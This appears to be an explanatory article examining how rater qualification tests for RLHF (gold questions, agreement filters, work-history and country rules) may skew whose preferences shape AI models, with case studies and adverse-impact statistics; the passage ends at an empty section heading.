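# Whether rater qualification tests skew whose preferences shape AI systems

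## What are rater qualification tests, and how could they influence an AI system?

A rater qualification test is a test that people must pass before an AI developer will pay them to judge text. Raters, also called annotators or labelers, read a language model's output and record an opinion on it, such as which of two answers is better or whether a reply is harmful. Developers train models on those opinions, so they have good reason to keep out people who click at random. But the test may also keep out careful people. If it turns away more people from one group than from another, and the two groups like different answers, the model's answers may end up reflecting the preferences of the group that passed more often.

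Whether this happens depends partly on how ratings turn into behaviour.

### From ratings to behaviour

A language model is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next. At that stage, it will continue a prompt rudely or falsely if its training data make such a continuation likely. Developers then adjust the model, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

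About 40 raters took part. They first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The raters then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, and the records of which output a rater judged better in each pair are called preference data.

OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. For two answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

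P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the data. If 60% of ratings favour A, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If 45% favour A, the gap is about −0.20, so the reward model scores B higher.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour the kinds of answer that score well. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from where it started. This step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the choices of a few dozen people shaped answers they never read. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model matched the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than "human values" more broadly.

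Training methods have since changed. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data. Raters' choices still drive the outcome in those methods. The bigger change is that AI systems now do much of the judging. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents of six model families and found that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data, which in some cases already makes up most of the total. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026, reports that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models, but that professional workforces still produce datasets for the most popular ones. Human raters therefore still have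 some influence on current models.

### Kinds of screen

A screen is any test or requirement that decides who may start or continue rating. Everyone who attempts it, pass or fail, belongs to the applicant pool. Researchers interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) described controls that they apply before a task, during it and after it, and many projects use several at once. The main kinds are these:

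- Eligibility rules admit people by a fixed characteristic. *ELI-Why* (2025), a study of AI-written explanations, took only US residents whose primary language was English. Researchers also tend to want a minimum level of education, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).
- Work-history requirements admit people with a good record on earlier jobs. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gives some workers a "Master" qualification, and Anthropic hired mainly from that group for an early project, as Chalkidis records.
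- Language and knowledge tests check whether a person can read the material. For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), which had people evaluate videos about research papers, candidates needed seven right answers out of ten on background concepts. Of 35 people, 24 qualified.
- Attention checks test whether a person read the instructions. One example, from *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), is "What is the third word on this page?"
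- Gold questions look like ordinary rating items, but the developer has fixed the correct answer in advance. The fixed answers together form the answer key.
- Agreement filters remove raters whose answers differ from those of the researchers or of other raters. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) did this with kappa, a statistic for how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce.
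- Removal during the work applies any of these tests to people who have already started. In the same argument-quality project, at least a fifth of each rater's judgments were on hidden test questions. A rater who failed more than a set share, such as 20%, lost the job, and the researchers ignored all of that person's judgments.

Screening can remove hundreds of raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 from a preference dataset built to capture a variety of opinions, because they failed multiple quality or performance checks. Other projects discard judgments rather than raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal behaviour.

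### What a wrong answer means

In an experiment for *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), workers judged whether captions matched pictures. One gold question paired the caption "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. The right answer is no, whatever the worker's country or moral outlook. Someone who answers yes wasn't looking, slipped, or didn't understand the English. The researchers allowed for slips by scoring each worker on the last 30 such questions.

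Suppose a gold question asks whether a joke about a priest is offensive, and the correct answer in the key is "no". A rater who answers "yes" may have clicked without reading, or may have read the joke carefully, perhaps more carefully than the person who wrote the key, and found it offensive. From this answer alone, the developer can't tell whether the rater was careless or has a different standard for what is offensive.

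Coyne's reason is that the standard for offensiveness consists of what some community believes or values, whereas the correct dose of a medication doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Coyne also distinguishes three roles that raters may have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public.

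A developer who wants raters to apply company policy can fairly test them against the company's answers, even on jokes. For factual questions, agreement between raters is also a reasonable sign of quality. But if the aim is to learn what the public finds offensive, Coyne advises against both gold labels and agreement tests, because excluding people who disagree with the designers removes the information the developer is paying for. That seems logically right to me, but the developer still needs some way to screen out careless raters.

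Many real screens mix both kinds of item. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of whether AI systems understand social norms, researchers screened 350 people, and only 33% passed. They had to pick the best action in a social situation, but also follow instructions, know the terminology and write suitable answers, so the pass rate can't show how many people failed because they held different norms.

One remedy is to use only gold questions with near-certain answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting the pairs for which a reward model is most confident about the human choice. In a test of this method, 90 people each judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Among the 45 people who saw ordinary-looking gold questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs,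 against 81.1% for those who missed at least one. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, and the gap was smaller, at 90.3% against 83.3%.

So good gold questions do pick out better work, at least on clear-cut items like the other seven. They can't do this where no answer is clearly right, as in Liu and colleagues' example of choosing between two competent short histories of the bed. The method is also somewhat circular, because a reward model assigns high confidence where earlier raters agreed. If those raters came from a narrow pool, its "certain" answers may be certain only within that pool. This might matter for questions about politeness, though it hardly matters for questions about smuggling weapons.

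Attention checks have a milder version of the same problem. One of the added lines in the Liu experiment told people to choose an answer that explained how to humiliate an ex-partner online, although the task was to choose the safer answer. A rater who stuck to the task would have failed the check. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) describes how some checks ask people about themselves, and attentive people who are hard on themselves give the "wrong" answer.

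Disagreement has two further causes unrelated to effort. First, raters may interpret the criteria differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean emotionally supportive could pay full attention and still miss a gold question about informativeness every time. Test designers look for such questions with a method called differential item functioning analysis. Second, people don't always repeat their own judgments. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. We can therefore infer little from a single miss on a question of taste.

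### Three links

A qualification test can skew a model only if it changes who is in the rater pool, the people it admits rate differently from the people it excludes, and that difference carries through training into the model's behavior.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to be raters, half from group X and half from group Y, and 80% of X and 30% of Y prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. Overall, 55% prefer the blunt answer, so a reward model trained on everyone's choices would score it slightly higher. Now add a language test that 30% of X and 60% of Y pass, which leaves 150 people from X and 300 from Y. If those who pass have the same tastes as the rest of their group, 210 of the 450, or 47%, prefer the blunt answer, and a reward model trained on their choices would score the gentle answer higher.

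The effect goes away if any link is broken. The share stays at 55% if both groups pass at the same rate, or if their pass rates differ but their tastes are the same. Even when the ratings shift towards gentle answers, the finished model may not, because other training data, AI feedback or the penalty on drifting can outweigh a small change in reward.

The example assumes that the screen selects people within each group regardless of their taste, but an agreement filter may not. It could pass X and Y at equal rates and still keep only the people in each group who prefer blunt answers. Equal pass rates across demographic groups therefore don't guarantee that the pool's opinions match those of the applicants.

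When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the make-up of a rater pool can greatly affect the ratings, but that is only one step in how a qualification test could influence a model. The researchers selected raters by consistency, not by group, and they regard such filtering as a way to remove noise. Changed labels also don't establish that a model trained on them would change.

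Some evidence suggests that screening did not skew InstructGPT toward unusual preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. If the screened raters had unusual tastes, the unscreened raters might have liked the model less. But the check was rough. Both groups came from the same vendors, so any filtering by the vendors applied to both, and InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with quite different tastes could agree on it. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and asked for work on inputs where people disagree.

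### The comparison with hiring tests

Employers have long used tests to choose among applicants, and the methods for checking those tests apply fairly well to rater qualification tests. One method is to calculate the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by that of the group that passes most often. In the example above, it is 30/60, or 0.5. Another is to assess validity, the degree to which evidence supports using the score for its stated purpose.

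The comparison with a warehouse that tests applicants on arithmetic weakens because a rater's opinions are the product, while a warehouse worker's opinions don't affect the counts. The warehouse can also check its test against an outside measure, such as how many orders go out wrong, and a developer can do the same for factual rating tasks. For matters of taste, there may be no outside measure. If the developer defines good work as agreement with the answer key, a test scored on that same key will look valid whatever the key contains.

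An unfair hiring test mainly hurts the applicants it rejects. An unfair rater screen costs rejected applicants their wages and may also affect millions of users who never applied. Either harm can occur without the other. A screen may fail one group far more often without changing the model, if the groups agree about the answers in question. It may also pass every group at the same rate and still filter out raters who hold a particular opinion.

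## What must people do to qualify as raters?

Applicants often have to pass several screens. A vendor or online marketplace checks where they live and what work they have done before. The developer then sets a test, and people who pass may need further training before their ratings count. Each step can exclude different people. A country restriction excludes people because of where they live, while a test scored against researchers' answers can exclude them for carelessness, weak English or disagreeing with the researchers.

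### OpenAI's test for InstructGPT

OpenAI found its candidates for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies raters, so any entry rules those firms had came first. OpenAI then set its own test. Customers' prompts could touch on sensitive subjects, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who would notice harmful outputs and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They looked at four things:

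- Flagging sensitive speech. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers, marking anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels.
- Ranking answers. Candidates ranked several model outputs by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
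- Writing answers. Candidates replied to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and took the average.
- Knowledge of cultural groups. Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. The researchers made the final choice by judgment, working from anonymized data.

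Anonymizing the data guards against researchers favouring certain names or nationalities, but not against bias in the test itself. This test relied heavily on the researchers' own opinions, because they supplied the answer key for flagging and ranking and graded the writing.

A 75% cutoff is fairly demanding for this kind of work. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers in an earlier project on summarizing text, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, agreed with each other (73% of the time). The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The raters OpenAI hired went on to agree with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened comparison group 77.3%.

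OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content about many cultural groups, but it said that it couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria for legal reasons. Instead, it asked people which groups they felt comfortable judging content about. This is a reasonable workaround, but it rewards confidence, so it may favor someone who wrongly claims to understand a group over a member who is modest about speaking for it.

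OpenAI later sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of the roughly 40 answered. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Seven other nationalities had one person each. Roughly three quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Half were men and 44% were women.

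These raters were young and highly educated, and most weren't American. We can't tell from the survey whether the test selected for these traits, because OpenAI published no demographics for the people it turned down. Filipino candidates may have passed more often than others, or less often, or the vendors may simply have sent a lot of them.

### A ten-question test at Meta

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a much stricter screen. Researchers at Meta chose 29 people from 1,000 applicants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare answers from their model, Humpback, with those of rival models. They used the raters' choices only to evaluate Humpback, not to train it, so a skewed pool could have distorted the reported results but not the model's behaviour.

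Applicants first needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 99%, and a mailing address in the United States, Great Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada or Ireland. The researchers initially also required Amazon's "Master" qualification, but dropped it because workers who had it cost more and their work wasn't significantly better.

The country list is a crude way to find people who read English well, because it leaves out India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people do. The United States and Canada are the only listed countries among the nationalities in OpenAI's survey, and most of the survey's respondents would have been ineligible if they lived in their home countries, however well they read English.

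To build the test, the researchers took 200 questions from the discussion sites Reddit and Stack Exchange and had a small language model write two answers to each. Four researchers chose the better answer in each pair. From the pairs on which all four agreed, the team picked ten that required careful reading. To pass, an applicant had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time, with "neither is better" counting as half an agreement. Applicants also had to explain each choice, and the researchers rejected those whose explanations were incoherent.

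The published screenshot of the test shows a question about the best species of moss for a rock garden in the American Midwest, with two answers, neither of which names a species. Answer A gives advice about winter cold and acidic soil and suggests visiting a nursery. Answer B wrongly says that moss is not a plant and tells the user to be more specific. A reader who wants practical help would probably choose A. Someone who values being asked for details might prefer B, and someone who wanted the name of a moss could reasonably find both answers inadequate.

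Agreement among four researchers is also weaker evidence of a right answer than it may seem. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A in some pair and 20% prefer B. Four people picked at random would all choose A about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), so the pair could meet the standard even though a fifth of the public sincerely prefers B. Four colleagues are probably more alike than four strangers, so they would agree unanimously more often.

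The high pass mark then magnifies small differences between applicants. Leave aside the "neither" option, and suppose that an applicant has the same chance p of agreeing with the researchers on every question, independently of the others. Passing requires at least nine matches out of ten, so the chance of passing is

P(pass) = 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰

An applicant who agrees with the researchers 90% of the time has a 74% chance of passing. At 80% agreement the chance is 38%, and at 70% it is 15%. If one group typically agrees with the researchers 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, the first group will pass about twice as often, and no one could tell why from the scores alone.

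If all 1,000 applicants had agreed with the researchers 70% of the time, about 150 should have passed the ten questions, but the researchers chose only 29. Either most applicants agreed less often than that, or many failed because of their explanations. Judging by how Li and colleagues describe the process, these applicants had probably already met the work-history rules. If so, a 99% approval rate was a poor guide to who would agree with the researchers.

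### Testing raters in 47 languages

A developer that wants ratings in Marathi or Swahili usually can't check them against its own staff's opinions, because the staff may not speak the language. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *MENLO*, which covers 47 language varieties, including romanized Hindi and several national forms of English. Their raters, recruited for another Meta project, scored AI answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, fit with local customs, and accuracy about local facts. The researchers trained AI judges on these scores, then used one of the judges to train a small language model.

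The researchers began with a pilot in five languages that they spoke themselves: Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian. They struggled to agree on whether an answer had the right local tone, so they made the guidelines more concrete. For instance, an answer with a "helpful" tone had to follow the user's instructions and sound caring. Across the five languages, the share of paired ratings that fell within one point of each other rose from 75% in the pilot to 84% in the final data, but in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Clearer guidelines can reduce disagreement about what the task is, but raters may still disagree about what sounds right in their language.

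For the full project, an outside vendor supplied three raters per language, and the researchers hired their own expert for each of 43 languages. The vendor verified each rater's identity and location and, when possible, recruited in places where people commonly used the language. Its raters had to earn a fluency certificate in the language and pass a quiz on the guidelines. The experts had a 30-minute language interview instead.

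Both groups then took practice tests on each of the four qualities. The researchers wrote the answer key. Raters who scored below the 80% pass mark went through retraining, although the paper also describes the screening tests as a way to filter out unreliable raters.

The practice tests used English examples, understandably, since the researchers could write a reliable answer key in English but not in all 47 varieties. A Marathi rater therefore had to judge politeness and humour in English before judging them in Marathi, and could do badly because of mediocre English despite being an excellent judge of Marathi. Passing also showed that a rater understood the researchers' criteria, but not necessarily that they had good judgment in the other language. The certificate and the interview partly made up for this by testing that language directly.

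Some criteria were matters of value. The tone guidelines, for instance, called for answers that weren't preachy. In one published example from the dataset, a user asks in Danish how to read tiny writing on their wrist during an exam. One answer, which received a 2, declines to help with cheating and offers study tips. The other, which received a 4, gives advice on placing the notes and reading them discreetly. The example shows the sort of judgment raters had to make, though it wasn't a practice question. A careful person who thinks an assistant shouldn't help people cheat could easily reverse the two scores.

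Retraining people instead of rejecting them avoids changing who is in the pool, but it may change how they answer. A pool that looks as varied as the applicants may therefore still give ratings close to the researchers' views.

By contrast, the test of social norms described in the previous section recruited only people in the United States. Its creators paid each candidate $1 to take the screening test, which a third of them passed. Ninety people eventually contributed 3,095 judgments, and 58% of these raters were White. That is about the same as White people's share of the US population, so the figure alone doesn't suggest that the screening test skewed the group. But as with InstructGPT, the figure covers only the people who were accepted. The test would have changed the racial mix considerably if 45% of the candidates were White, but not if 58% were. In either case, the country rule had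 already excluded people who learned their social norms in other countries and still lived there.

### Earning a work history

A test takes minutes or hours, but a work-history requirement can take months to meet. Amazon Mechanical Turk records how many tasks each worker has completed to a client's satisfaction and what share of the worker's submissions clients have approved. Clients can hide their tasks from anyone below a chosen level. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examines the burden on workers of reaching these levels.

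The minimum number of approved tasks that workers needed varied. A few research papers reported a minimum of 1,000, and guides for survey researchers suggested 100. But Amazon's own blog mentioned the requirement in four posts, using 5,000 in three and 10,000 in the other. Workers on discussion forums told newcomers that most of the better-paying clients wanted at least 1,000, and often 5,000 or 10,000. The study concludes that 5,000 or more was common.

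Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to complete 5,000 tasks, with a median of 2.25 months. At 20 hours a week, this comes to almost 200 hours, or about 140 seconds per task. The paper's abstract calls this "full time effort", but the calculation assumes half-time work. The estimate is based on a handful of forum posts, so it could be far off. At that rate, the 1,000 tasks that Li and colleagues required would take about 39 hours.

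Pay during this period is very low. The median wage on the platform was $2.54 an hour, compared with $4.14 for tasks that required a minimum number of approvals and a federal minimum wage of $7.25. Almost 200 hours of work would earn about $500 at the median wage and about $1,400 at the minimum wage. In the study, about 80% of the tasks open to new workers paid less than ten cents, so 5,000 of those would earn less than $500. A client who insists on paying raters fairly but admits only those with 5,000 approvals is in effect asking them to work for someone else at an unfair wage first. People who need money soon may give up before they qualify for the better jobs.

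The obvious defence of the rule is that experienced workers do better work. To test this, the study divided US workers into 15 groups by number of approved tasks and approval rate, and had 12 to 15 people from each group do each of two jobs. One was to mark every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document. The other was to score how positive or negative ten short texts were.

Approval rate mattered in both the marking job and the sentiment job. Fewer than a quarter of workers with rates below 99% did well on the marking job. The number of approved tasks was a less consistent guide. Among workers with rates of 99% or more, the more experienced marked better, but on the sentiment job the middle groups did worse than both the least and the most experienced. The study concludes that clients could lower the minimum to 2,500 approved tasks without much loss of quality, and perhaps lower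 still for some jobs. A minimum of 2,500 would halve the qualifying work. The exact threshold is uncertain because each group had so few people, but the argument for trying a lower one seems strong.

The two jobs also measured somewhat different things. The marking job had an answer key prepared by expert annotators, and finding the correct mentions mostly required close reading. In the sentiment job, good workers were those whose scores came close to the scores in an existing dataset, so a careful worker with an unusual reaction to a film review would have looked worse. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using work history to find people who read closely than for using it to find people with sound opinions.

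Requiring a high approval rate has its own problem, since clients decide what to approve. Under a 99% rule, a worker with 1,000 completed tasks can have ten rejections and still qualify, while a newcomer with 100 can have only one. Two clients who unfairly reject good work, or reject answers they merely disagree with, could shut that newcomer out of the better jobs. The study warns that its findings might encourage clients to rely on approval rates, leaving workers more exposed to unfair rejections.

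Replacing the requirement with a test doesn't necessarily eliminate unpaid work either. If a client puts screening questions at the start of a job and pays only those who pass, the people who fail have worked for nothing. The study instead recommends a short paid task that is open to almost everyone, followed by an invitation to those who did well. The social-norms test, which paid every candidate a dollar, is an example.

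### What developers and researchers disclose

We know about the screens described so far because researchers included them in the appendices of their papers. Companies publish less about how they choose raters for their main products. Chalkidis used the same ten questions to review public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The review covered documents up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. One question was how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters.

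The companies mostly disclosed the form of the task, such as whether raters compared two answers or edited one. They gave limited detail about how they selected and trained raters, or how raters' backgrounds might influence the data. Disclosure had also worsened, and recent documents often omitted how the company collected human feedback. Chalkidis excluded another developer, Mistral, because its documents didn't meaningfully discuss these practices.

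InstructGPT's appendix is several years old, and OpenAI may no longer use its 75% cutoff. The appendix is still valuable because the documents that Chalkidis examined give little information about what score a person needs to rate answers for GPT-5 or Claude 4. Companies may have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a published test is easier to cheat on and raters' personal details deserve protection. Neither reason applies to an overall pass rate, or to pass rates for groups large enough that no individual could be identified.

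Academic papers give more detail, but they leave similar gaps. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at leading venues for language technology research. The audit used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to record which details each paper gave.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
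|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited people | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items rated | 86.0% |
| Release of the guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report where their raters came from, such as Mechanical Turk, but about three in four don't report how well the raters knew the language. A paper counts as reporting recruitment even if it only names a marketplace, so it may not describe the test people took or how many failed it.

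Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that researchers may have followed practices their papers don't mention. Many surely trained their raters without saying so. The percentages are also approximate. On 72 tasks people had checked by hand, the AI model's records matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other. Reporting across the whole field may be worse, because the team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation" and so probably found papers that took more care than usual over the subject.

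Reporting was improving before 2022, when the main conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their data and raters. It continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly, and the audit found no evidence of a substantial immediate jump. Papers that used people to judge a model's output reported less than papers that used them to build a dataset. This is unfortunate because judgments of model output are the most likely to depend on taste.

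Raters' demographics were among the details that papers most often left out. Papers on hate speech, humour or political stance, where a rater's background can plainly affect judgments, reported demographics somewhat more often than other papers, but their reporting overall was no stronger. None of the 72 hand-checked tasks came with information about raters' political views, and very few gave their country of origin. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective language report age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation where these are relevant, but they also warn against collecting sensitive details that a project doesn't need or can't keep safe.

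## How is an unequal pass rate measured, and when does the law treat it as discrimination?

Even if developers published pass rates for each group, readers would need a way to tell a serious gap from a trivial or accidental one. They could use the arithmetic that employers use for hiring tests. The related law is less helpful because it mainly protects employees in the United States, and many raters are freelancers or live elsewhere.

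### The adverse impact ratio

Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B take a test for raters, and 120 from A and 40 from B pass. The pass rates are 60% and 40%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the adverse impact ratio:

ratio = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

A ratio of 1 means both groups passed equally often. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. Group B would have needed 48 passes, eight more than it got, to reach 0.8.

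The ratio also gives the effect on the rater pool. B had half as many applicants as A. Multiplying that half by 0.67 gives a third, so the pool has a third as many people from B as from A, and B's share has fallen from 33% to 25%. The same calculation works for any test. If everyone who passes does about the same amount of rating, B's share of the preference data falls by the same amount.

The gap can look much larger if we compare failure rates instead. Suppose 98% of A and 90% of B pass an attention check. The ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above 0.8, and B's share of the pool would fall only from 33% to about 31%. But people in B fail five times as often. This gap affects the model little but possibly matters a lot to the people who lose the work, so a developer should ideally publish each group's pass rate so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

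Small groups can also distort the comparison, so it makes sense to require a minimum size for the comparison group. If two people from Iceland take a test and both pass, their 100% pass rate becomes the benchmark, and every nationality with a pass rate under 80% appears to suffer adverse impact.

### Could the gap be luck?

A two-proportion test compares the gap between two pass rates with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

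z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two groups' pass rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined pass rate, 160/300 or 53%. The denominator is 0.061, so z = 0.20/0.061, or about 3.3. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap this large would occur in roughly one in a thousand tests. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the groups had equal chances.

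With a tenth as many people, 12 of 20 pass from A and 4 of 10 from B. The pass rates and the ratio are the same, but z is only about 1.0, and chance would produce a gap this large about 30% of the time. (Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives 44%.) If one more person from B had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give a similar example of two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. The disparity means much more at a firm with 100 applicants of each sex than at a firm with ten of each. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

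A margin of error on the ratio itself is helpful. In the larger example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.87, which is strong evidence that the groups pass at different rates but weaker evidence that the true ratio is below 0.8. In the smaller example, the interval runs from 0.29 to 1.54, so group B might actually pass more often.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 20,000 people from each group take a test and 60% and 59% pass, z is about 2.0, which is statistically significant, but the ratio of the pass rates is 0.98, a gap too small to matter much. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data, a significance test will detect small, idiosyncratic biases that may not merit legal action. Courts therefore tend to consider both the size of a gap and its significance.

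Statistical significance matters less if the concern is whose preferences the model learns. If bad luck is the reason only 4 of 10 people from B pass, the model still learns from 12 people from A and 4 from B. A developer that hires a few dozen raters once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can end up with a skewed pool by chance. Luck evens out over many rounds of hiring, but a biased test keeps skewing the pool in the same direction.

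### How the pass mark changes the ratio

Suppose scores in groups A and B follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, and B's average is half a standard deviation below A's. The ratio of their pass rates then depends heavily on where the developer sets the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below A's mean | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 | 0.82 |
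| At A's mean | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation above A's mean | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 | 0.42 |
| Two standard deviations above A's mean | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.27 |

The people and the questions are the same in every row. The test satisfies the four-fifths rule at the lowest cutoff, but at the highest cutoff a member of A is almost four times as likely to pass as a member of B. The ratio between the pass rates grows because a bell curve thins out faster the further you go from its middle, and a high cutoff is further from B's middle than from A's.

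The same thing happens with the ten-question test that Li and colleagues used at Meta. If one group agrees with the researchers 90% of the time and another 80%, the ratio of their pass rates is about 0.51 when passing requires nine matches out of ten, but 0.89 when it requires seven. The lower pass mark may let in more careless people, though, because someone who agrees with the researchers 70% of the time has a 65% chance of passing instead of 15%.

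Raghavan and Kim think this sensitivity to the cutoff is a weakness of the ratio. They compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first breaches the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81, even though the gap between its hiring rates excludes far more Black applicants. They reasonably doubt that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity. If these were rater screens, however, the first would skew whose preferences end up in the data slightly more, because it reduces the number of Black raters relative to white raters by 25%, compared with 19% for the second.

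A developer could also pick whichever cutoff makes the pass rates look most equal. Raghavan and Kim point out that this can hide a disparity if later decisions depend on the scores. For example, a vendor might admit nearly everyone and then offer most of the work to the top scorers. The pass rates would be nearly equal, but group B would still contribute few of the ratings.

### Several screens in a row

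Small disparities multiply. Suppose applicants face a language test, then a test with gold questions, then a trial period, and that at each stage 80% of the remaining members of A pass and 68% of the remaining members of B. The ratio at each stage is 0.85, so each satisfies the four-fifths rule. Overall, 51% of A and 31% of B get through, and the ratio is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

Two such stages are already enough to take it below 0.8, at 0.72.

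A marketplace, a vendor and the developer may each run one stage of rater screening. Each could check its own stage and find nothing alarming without knowing the combined ratio. To calculate that ratio, someone would need to follow the same applicants through every stage.

### Who counts as an applicant?

So far, "applicant" has meant anyone who attempts the test. But country rules and work-history requirements exclude some people before the test, and others choose not to take it.

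Suppose that in the earlier example, 250 people from A and 400 from B originally applied, but a country rule excluded 50 from A and 300 from B, leaving the 200 and 100 who took the test. The ratio for the test is still 0.67. Over the whole process, though, 48% of A got through (120 of 250) and 10% of B (40 of 400), so the ratio falls to 0.21, with most of the disparity coming from the country rule rather than the test.

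When some members of a group choose not to take the test, the ratio of pass rates can improve even though fewer people from that group enter the pool. Suppose workers on a forum warn that the test is hard on non-native speakers, and half of group B skips it. The 50 who take it are the most confident, and 35 of them pass. B's pass rate is now 70%, higher than A's, so the test appears to have no adverse impact on B, even though the pool contains 35 people from B instead of 40.

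Recruitment can have the opposite effect, lowering the ratio while raising B's share of the pool. If the developer invites another 100 people from B who have less experience, and 20 of them pass, B's pass rate drops to 30% and the ratio to 0.5, but B's share of the pool rises from 25% to 33%. Raghavan and Kim note that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule mention both problems: special recruitment can bring in more applicants from a disadvantaged group, and discrimination can discourage others in that group from applying.

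Courts often argue over the comparison population too. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of whether to compare the share of women among Brooklyn firefighters with the share of women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City, where the applicants come from. Some cases have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

For a rater screen, the right comparison group depends on the question. To find out whether a test disadvantages group B, we should look at everyone who attempted it. To find out whether the whole process does, we need to look at everyone who wanted the work, which is harder to establish because people who never apply leave no record. To find out whether the rater pool resembles the people who use the model, we need to compare it with those users, since pass rates alone aren't enough to show this.

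### Where the four-fifths rule came from

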